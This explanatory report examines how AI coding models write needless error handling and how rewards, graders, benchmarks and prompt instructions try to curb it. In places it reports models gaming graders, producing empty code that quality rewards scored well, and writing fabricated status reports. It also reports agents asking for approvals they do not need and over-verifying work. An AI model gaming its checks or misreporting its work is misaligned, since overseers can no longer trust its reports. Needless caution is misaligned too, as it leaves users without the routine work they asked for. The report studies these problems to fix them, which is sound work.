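Robeyns and Aitchison tried the reward on three small open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 200 Python problems, most of them designed to bring out quality faults, including in exception handling and missing values. Each problem gave the model poor code to improve. The training method, GRPO, has a model write several solutions to each problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models without the quality part of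 the reward. On problems held back from training, the results were:

| Model | Quality without the quality reward | Quality with it | Correctness without the quality reward | Correctness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Code quality rose for all three models. OLMo's correctness fell by more than a quarter, although the paper concludes that correctness did not suffer. The low weight on tests could explain the drop, but with only one result per model, it could also be chance.

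The researchers worried that the models had learned to exploit the checkers, so they showed expert programmers pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models without telling them which model wrote which. The experts preferred the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that people could detect the improvement as well as the checkers could. However, the researchers only asked the experts to choose the higher-quality snippet, so some may have chosen code because it looked careful.

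The paper's examples suggest this is possible. In one problem, a function adds up the list items whose positions are Fibonacci numbers. The model trained without the quality reward wrote a handler that skips out-of-range positions, but the handler can never run because the function has already limited the positions to those within the list. The quality-trained model left out the handler but added a check that returns 0 for an empty list, which the rest of its function would do anyway. If the list were missing rather than empty, the check would also return 0, while the other model's version would stop with an error.

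In another example, a function multiplies a series of numbers. The quality-trained model's version returns 1 if its input isn't a list. Given 2 and 3 in a tuple, another common Python container, it would return 1, while the other model's version would return 6. A checker that looks for bad exception handlers would miss this bug because no exception is involved.

These are a few chosen examples, and some may contain bugs, according to the paper. They show that a reward can remove one form of performative caution and leave another, but not how often that happened. The results combine all four areas into one score, so the rise in quality could have come from fewer swallowed exceptions, better security or just more type annotations.

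### Penalties for clutter

Cosine's penalties come closer to the complaint about clutter. Lumen Outpost is a version of the open model Kimi K2.6 that the company trained to produce less "slop", a common term for low-quality AI output. According to Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026), the training first verifies that an edit is correct and then grades its quality. The graders subtract reward for:

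- unnecessary branching, deep nesting and over-engineering
- duplicating something the project already has
- leaving unused code behind
- departing from the project's conventions

They add reward for small changes and for reusing existing code. Cosine has not published the size of any of these, so we cannot work out how the three refund functions would score.

The graders assess each edit together with the surrounding code, which they need to recognise an unnecessary branch. This could solve part of the problem in the worked example, since a grader that can read the web framework's code might find that the user is never missing. Cosine does not report how often its graders correctly judge whether a branch is unnecessary.

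Cosine's product page, *New Lumen Outpost is live*, criticizes AI assistants for often adding "defensive checks for impossible states", which are half of the definition of performative caution. But its description of the training lists no separate penalty for such checks, so they would have to count as unnecessary branching or over-engineering. The model's technical description, *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27*, lists penalties for dead code, duplication, unnecessary abstractions and noisy comments, but has no separate penalty for defensive checks either. Neither account of the training mentions swallowed exceptions or security.

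Cosine measured the result with Slop-Bench, its internal benchmark for code quality. In Cosine's *Lumen Outpost Benchmark Report* (2026), Lumen Outpost scored 25.4%, compared with 19.8% for its base model, Kimi K2.6, and 25.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 5.6-point gain over the base model suggests that the training changed the code. But Slop-Bench measures much the same things that the training rewarded, and an AI judge supplies part of the score. The 0.4-point lead over GPT-5.5 means little without the number of tasks or a margin of error.

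The penalties did not make the model worse at solving problems overall. On Niche-Bench, another internal benchmark with tasks in 13 programming languages, the share of tasks it solved within three attempts rose from 48.3% to 53.9%. This is a gain of 5.6 percentage points, or 11.6% in relative terms, which the product page incorrectly lists as 11.6 points.

In COBOL, an old language that banks still use, the score did fall, from 70.8% to 68.8%. Cosine thinks the training inadvertently penalised the step-by-step style of COBOL programs, but a two-point difference could also be chance. If Cosine is right, this is a mild case of the danger in the worked example, because the graders marked down code that the task needed.

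### Rubrics and attempts to cheat the graders

For SWE-1.5, Cognition used three kinds of grader, often on the same task. Ordinary tests checked whether the code worked. Rubrics scored its quality and the model's approach. For features of a whole product, an AI agent tried out the result in a browser.

The browser agent might catch some failures that a simple test misses. In the shop whose price lookup returns 0 on an error, an agent that tried to buy something might notice that everything was free. But the agent would be unlikely to trigger an error handler unless something failed during its visit.

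Teo and colleagues also had experts look for ways to get a good score without doing the work, a process they call reward hardening. They report that several rounds of this exposed many gaps in ordinary tests and greatly reduced the number of bad solutions that passed, though they give no figures and say the method needs more research. Hardening is relevant to performative caution because an error handler that turns a crash into a pass exploits this kind of gap. It helps less with a rubric that rewards needless checks, since an expert looking for cheats may not see an extra check as cheating.

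The published results do not show whether this training reduced the "excessive try-catch blocks". Cognition reported SWE-1.5's speed and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that tests whether code works. It did not compare the model with a copy trained on tests alone, which would have tested its explanation for the excessive blocks. Cognition trained SWE-1.5 on these tasks at a relatively small scale and expected larger effects on code quality in later models.

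The three attempts differ in how much they measured:

| | Checker-based reward | Lumen Outpost | SWE-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earned reward | Format, tests and few findings by code checkers | Correct edits with little complexity, duplication or dead code | Tests, quality rubrics and trials in a browser |
| What the developers measured | Checker score, tests and experts' preferences | Slop-Bench and Niche-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro and speed |
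| Who measured it | The researchers, using blinded experts | The company | The company |
| Needless error handling | Bad handlers counted in the total only | No separate figure | No figure |
| Security of the code | Counted in the total only | No figure | No figure |

### Training for security and quality together

Security is harder to reward than correctness because developers seldom have a test for every possible attack. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, recommends running the code as the main source of reward for repairing ordinary bugs. It notes that developers often can't get dependable results this way for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Developers then use substitutes, such as labels or similarity to a known repair.

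Another substitute is a security checker. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) bases 0.6 of the reward on tests and 0.4 on a score from Bandit. But Bandit found nothing wrong with any program in the pilot evaluation, so every model received a perfect security score. A model can't learn to prefer one program to another from a score that is the same for both. A clean report also doesn't show that the programs were safe, because a pattern checker like Bandit can't determine, for example, who should be allowed to refund an order.

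A model rewarded only for security could earn that reward by writing an empty program, which has no vulnerabilities. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) addresses this by comparing each new program with what the model wrote before the security training. A program earns a high reward only if a vulnerability detector classifies it as secure and it keeps the structure of the earlier version. Large changes in length reduce the reward.

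That should discourage a model from deleting working code to look safe, but it may also preserve clutter. If the earlier version was full of needless handlers, removing them all would make the program much shorter and could lower the model's reward, because the comparison can't distinguish removing clutter from removing something useful.

According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review from October, REAL is the clearest attempt to train for security, maintainability and correctness together. REAL, presented in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), combines functional tests with automatic analysis of the code. The review reports that when REAL's developers rewarded quality alone, the model learned to produce empty code or comments, which scored well because they contained no faults. The formulas that Robeyns and Aitchison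 used would in principle allow the same trick, although their results show no sign that the two larger models used it.

REAL doesn't show whether one model can learn to write code that is both secure and free of clutter. It measures maintainability with a type checker, which detects mismatched data types but would usually accept an unnecessary error handler. It also measures security and maintainability on different tasks, so its results can't show that the same program improved in both.

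Some evidence suggests that pushing for security adds clutter to code. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes the data preparation for LPO, another method of security training, in which repeated rounds of security improvement produced "overengineered and low quality code". Models trained on that code became less useful for programming. The description doesn't specify what the extra code was, but needless checks are a likely candidate.

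Other studies could easily have missed such an effect. Of the 124 studies in the review, only 15 measured any quality they weren't trying to improve, and none of the security studies in its tables reported readability. The review also found no well-documented study that used a reward model with readability criteria in training and then checked the result with independent measures. Work from 2026 does train models for both security and working code, but the published results don't show whether the safer models also write more performative caution.

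### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Evaluation has moved closer to the judgment of people who maintain real projects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review AI-written patches that had already passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected many of the AI-written patches.

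Asking maintainers about every new patch is slow. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition that applies maintainers' standards automatically. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed what a solution must do before they would merge it, along with less important points such as style. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, as in the fourth and fifth rewards for the refund function. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other points it satisfies.

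Several of the criteria could catch performative caution:

- limits on which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add
- an AI judge that compares the change with the maintainer's written standards
- a rule that the agent's new tests must fail on the original code

The last rule targets tests that are only for show. Dipongkor and colleagues found many agent-written tests that added no coverage of the agent's changes beyond what existing tests provided. A test that never runs the changed code would normally pass both before and after the change, and so would break the rule.

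The maintainers can also reject code that behaves correctly. One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, but bypassed it for the remaining lines and sent them directly to the same place. The output is the same for now, but if someone later changes where the function prints, the first line will go to the new place and the rest to the old one. Under the task's criteria, this is a reason not to merge the code. A maintainer could write a similar criterion against a needless handler, but would have to think of it in advance.

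To find weak criteria, the writers of each task tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and used Cognition's own agent to look for more ways to cheat. They also wrote good alternatives to their own solutions to check that the criteria accepted them, and wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them. Most graders are tested much less carefully. The AI judge may still be biased, and Lu and colleagues do not report whether it gives higher scores to code that looks careful.

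At its release in June 2026, FrontierCode was hard for every model. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October, with larger tasks, 43% more essential requirements and, for the first time, security patches as a task category. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes correctness conditions that an agent should infer. For example, if the same bug occurs in two parts of the code and the prompt mentions only one, the agent should fix both. An agent that required a one-time code in a new login function but left the old login open would fail such a test.

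A requirement to be thorough counterbalances limits on the size of a change. An agent risks scoring zero if it leaves out a necessary check, but it may exceed the limits or lose points for quality if it adds checks everywhere. How well the two balance depends on each maintainer's criteria. The thoroughness requirement could encourage extra checks if nothing else in the task penalizes them.

Code that meets a maintainer's standard can still be insecure. While preparing the new tasks, Cognition used an AI agent to audit the projects' own solutions, and the agent found a vulnerability in one of them. The final reference solution differs from the original project's in 80% of the tasks, partly because such reviews found mistakes in unusual cases.

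The new version separates the models more widely. Each score is for the reasoning effort at which the model did best:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition runs the benchmark and also sells models that appear on it. Outsiders can't check the criteria because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. The drop for Cognition's own model, SWE-2, is some reassurance that the company did not design the new version to favor its products.

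These benchmarks also show progress since SWE-1.5. Its successor, SWE-1.6, scored 9.4% on the hardest 100 tasks of FrontierCode 1.1. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that the next model scored 42.3%, compared with 30.1% for the open model they started from. They hardened the training tasks against cheating but also changed much else, so the gain can't be credited to better graders alone.

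For SWE-2, Cognition added a penalty for cost. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward as

R = S − λC

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets the size of the penalty for each level of reasoning effort. This breaks the tie at a silent fork. If a careful and an excessive attempt are equally likely to succeed, the excessive one now earns less because it costs more.

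Users had complained that SWE-1.7 explored and thought too much on simple tasks. At its medium setting, SWE-2 took 58% fewer turns on the same benchmark and scored higher, although it also started from a stronger model. A cost penalty should work well against repeated searches and test runs. It gives the model little reason to leave out a needless handler, since four extra lines barely increase the penalty. It also penalises useful checking as much as useless checking.

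By November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 24.1% for SWE-2. Claude Opus 5.5 led that comparison with 47.3%. Cognition attributes much of the gain to training for general intelligence and long tasks. A FrontierCode score combines correctness, scope and quality, so a model's score can rise a great deal even if it writes as many needless checks as before.

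The announcement also describes a large improvement in cybersecurity. The score on ExploitGym, which measures how often a model can carry out a working attack on software, rose from 12.1% to 27.3%. A model could use what it knows about attacks to write safer code, but the benchmark does not test whether it does.

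## Instructions that tell models to add fewer checks

Adding an instruction takes only a few lines of text, whereas changing what graders reward means training a model again. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish sample instructions against performative caution that developers can put in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's request. Both companies evidently thought the behaviour worth countering, but they have published little about how well the instructions work. An instruction that is too broad could also lead the model to leave out a check the program needs.

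### OpenAI's rules against hidden failures

OpenAI's *Model guidance* includes a full prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for coding agents. The prompt tells the model "do not add broad try/catch blocks or success-shaped fallbacks". It also forbids silent failures, in which a function returns early on invalid input without logging the problem or notifying anyone. This function, which imports a customer's address book, does all of these things:

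```python
def import_contacts(path):
    if not path.endswith(".csv"):
        return
    try:
        contacts = read_csv(path)
    except Exception:
        contacts = []
    return {"status": "imported", "count": len(contacts)}
```

The bare "return" near the top is a silent failure. If the file is the wrong type, the function ends without reporting that the import never started. The try/catch block is broad because it uses "except Exception". The empty list is a success-shaped fallback because it lets the function report a completed import of zero contacts.

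A version that follows the rules still checks the file type:

```python
def import_contacts(path):
    if not path.endswith(".csv"):
        raise ValueError("expected a .csv file")
    contacts = read_csv(path)
    return {"status": "imported", "count": len(contacts)}
```

These rules govern what a program does after something goes wrong. They would rule out the permission check that returns True on an error, even though it logs a warning, because OpenAI also tells the model to pass errors on or make them visible. But they don't forbid a check that can never trigger.

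Other lines in the same prompt could encourage unnecessary code. OpenAI tells the model to preserve intended behaviour and to "gate or flag intentional changes", which can leave an old path in place beside the new one. It also tells the model to make reasonable assumptions and avoid ending with a question unless it is truly blocked. An agent that can't easily ask whether an old app still calls a function has more reason to keep a compatibility wrapper, though this is an inference, not something OpenAI reports.

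OpenAI tuned the prompt as a whole against internal tests of correctness, completeness, quality, tool use and readiness to act. It gives no separate result for the lines on error handling and does not count them among the prompt's most critical parts, which cover persistence, exploring the project, using tools and designing web pages.

### Anthropic's rule against impossible cases

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers a sample instruction that includes the line "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen." Under this instruction, the model should trust internal code and the framework's guarantees, and validate only at system boundaries, such as user input and external APIs (outside services that the program calls).

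This rule would remove all three useless checks from the function that shows customers their invoices. It would not clearly forbid the shop's price lookup from returning 0 when the database is down, because that failure can happen. OpenAI's rules have the opposite gap, so a developer who wanted to exclude both kinds of performative caution would need both sets of rules.

Anthropic suggests the instruction for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which tend to over-engineer by creating extra files, adding needless abstractions and building in flexibility nobody requested. Anthropic's description of this tendency doesn't mention error handling, so the instruction's line against needless checks is only indirect evidence that these models wrote them.

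Neither company's advice shows why models add so many checks, because a developer would write much the same instruction whether a model had picked up the habit from human code, tests or human raters. Cognition went further and blamed rewards based only on tests, but it did not test that explanation.

### How the advice changed between models

Anthropic warns developers to treat a technique that names a model as measured on that model, and to test it before using it on another. The tendencies it describes have indeed changed, as a comparison with Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* and *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* shows:

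| Model | Tendency | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Extra files, needless abstractions, unrequested flexibility | Keep changes minimal and don't handle impossible errors |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unrequested tidying and refactoring at higher effort settings | The same, and avoid compatibility code where possible |
| Claude Opus 5 | Too much verification when an older prompt demands it | Remove the demand |
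| Claude Fable 5.1 | Unrequested fixes, extended behaviour, surplus test files | Report other problems instead of fixing them |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Repeating existing code, or reporting nearby problems without fixing them | State who owns the code |

The entry for Opus 5 fits its high rate of needless precautions in ParanoiaEval, which counted surplus test runs as well as surplus code.

For Fable 5, Anthropic repeats the rule about impossible scenarios and adds one against feature flags and backwards-compatibility shims. A feature flag switches between old and new behaviour, and a shim is a wrapper that keeps old callers working. The second rule applies only "when you can just change the code", which depends on whether anything outside the project calls that code. OpenAI's advice to gate or flag intentional changes is nearly the opposite, so the two companies disagree about when to keep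 an old code path.

Anthropic's page on Fable 5.2 also has advice on "caution that builds up". Anthropic uses the phrase for agents that ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. The advice is about how the agent behaves, not about accumulated checks in the code it writes, though the phrase could easily be read that way.

An instruction can go out of date when the model changes. Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes too much, so a developer might tell it to report nearby bugs instead of fixing them. Fable 5.2 already reports bugs without fixing them in some cases, and the same instruction would probably make it do so more often. Anthropic also found that skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 if written for earlier models, and can make its output worse.

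In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. That figure covers the whole prompt, so it doesn't show that these models had stopped writing needless checks.

### Project rules and a second pass

Programmers can also put standing instructions in a file that the agent reads when it starts work. For Codex, this file is usually called AGENTS.md. Codex collects these files from the user's settings folder and from each folder between the top of the project and the one where the agent is working. It places their contents before the user's request, and instructions from deeper folders override earlier ones. OpenAI says it trained the model to follow these instructions closely. A team could therefore discourage needless checks across a project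 but set a stricter rule for the folder that handles public web forms.

Some programmers write rules that go further than the companies' samples. They tell the agent to let errors reach the caller, not to check for fields that an object should always have, and not to use invalid default values after an error. They also tell it to assume that data exists if it is fairly certain that the data should exist.

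Another approach is to have the agent reread its changes after writing them and replace any placeholder value that stands in for a failure. In the shop's price lookup, the agent would replace "return 0" with a line such as this:

```python
raise PriceLookupError(f"could not read the price of {item}")
```

The reasoning is that a model may miss some instructions while it writes, but notice the lapse when it checks for it. Anthropic gives some support for this by recommending that users ask a model to check its answer against stated criteria. It says this catches errors reliably in coding, though it advises against such requests for Opus 5. Anthropic also found that, on long tasks with Fable 5, a separate agent starting fresh tends to check work better than the original agent. Neither piece of advice is specifically about placeholder values.

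A second pass of this kind is also less likely to remove a necessary check, because it keeps the test for a failure and changes what happens afterward. It could still cause harm where a program should continue after a failure, as in the program that copies files off a failing disk.

### Measured effects of instructions

The closest published measurement comes from Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1. Anthropic instructed the model to limit the tests it saved and not to fix or extend anything outside the task unless the requested behaviour depended on it. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that the instruction substantially reduced unrequested additions and saved test code, with no measurable change in how often the model completed its task. This suggests that an instruction can reduce surplus work with little effect on task completion, but the result concerns extra fixes and tests, not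 needless checks or swallowed exceptions.

Instructions have had very different effects on other behaviours. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5 to compare each claim in a progress report with the actual results "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to provoke them. These false reports resemble success-shaped fallbacks, since both indicate a success that did not happen. But Anthropic also reports that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. Performative caution could be as easy to change as the false reports or as difficult as the deliberation.

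Project files can change the code an agent writes. Codex sometimes rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file, as one would expect from a model trained to follow such files closely. But that file described the project's design and did not tell the agent how to handle errors.

The rule about impossible scenarios helps only if the agent can recognise them. In ParanoiaEval, agents often guarded against failures that the state of the project ruled out, but they had not been told to leave checks out. If they knew the failures were impossible and added the checks out of habit, such an instruction might work well. If they had not realised the failures were impossible, they would have to keep the checks or guess whether they were needed.

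A fair test of an instruction to add fewer checks would run the same tasks with and without it, and count necessary and useless checks separately. Suppose the instruction reduced useless checks from 30 to 10 per 100 runs. That would be a clear improvement if the agent still wrote the necessary check in 90 of those runs, but the instruction would do more harm than good if that number fell to 60. The total number of checks would fall in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish between them.

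### Necessary checks that a broad rule could remove

The studies of missing checks found that models already leave out some of the validation a program needs, so an order to write less of it carries a risk. The risk is greatest where outside data has passed through the program's own storage and now looks internal. Suppose customers upload attachments to a website, which stores each file's name in its database. Another part of the site later opens the file:

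```python
def open_attachment(record):
    path = (UPLOADS / record.filename).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(UPLOADS):
        raise ValueError("attachment is outside the upload folder")
    return path.open("rb")
```

Here "UPLOADS" is the full path of the folder for uploaded files. The check guards against path traversal by refusing any name that leads outside that folder. Because the name comes from the site's own database, an agent told to trust internal code might leave the check out. That would be harmless if the upload form had already rejected such names, but if the form had checked only the file's size, a customer might be able to open other files on the server.

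Anthropic's sample instruction keeps validation of user input, and the file name is user input that was stored in a database. But the agent has to trace the name back to the form to find that out. The instruction's two examples of a boundary don't include databases, stored files or messages from other programs. Anthropic lists literal instruction following as a distinctive trait of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and a model with that trait might treat the two examples as the full list.

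The rule also gives little help with permission checks. An agent could validate every input at the boundary, as instructed, and still leave out the ownership check that the invoice page needs.

Rules that let the agent assume anything it is fairly certain of are even riskier. If a field is missing by accident from one request in a million, assuming it is present will rarely cause trouble. But an attacker who controls the request can omit it every time, so the accidental rate doesn't measure the security risk.

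OpenAI's rules carry less of this risk because they don't discourage checks. Their main danger is that a program may stop when it should continue. If the address-book import raises an error at the first malformed line, one bad contact blocks all the others. But the rules forbid broad handlers, not narrow ones, so the function could catch that error, skip the line and tell the customer which contact it left out.
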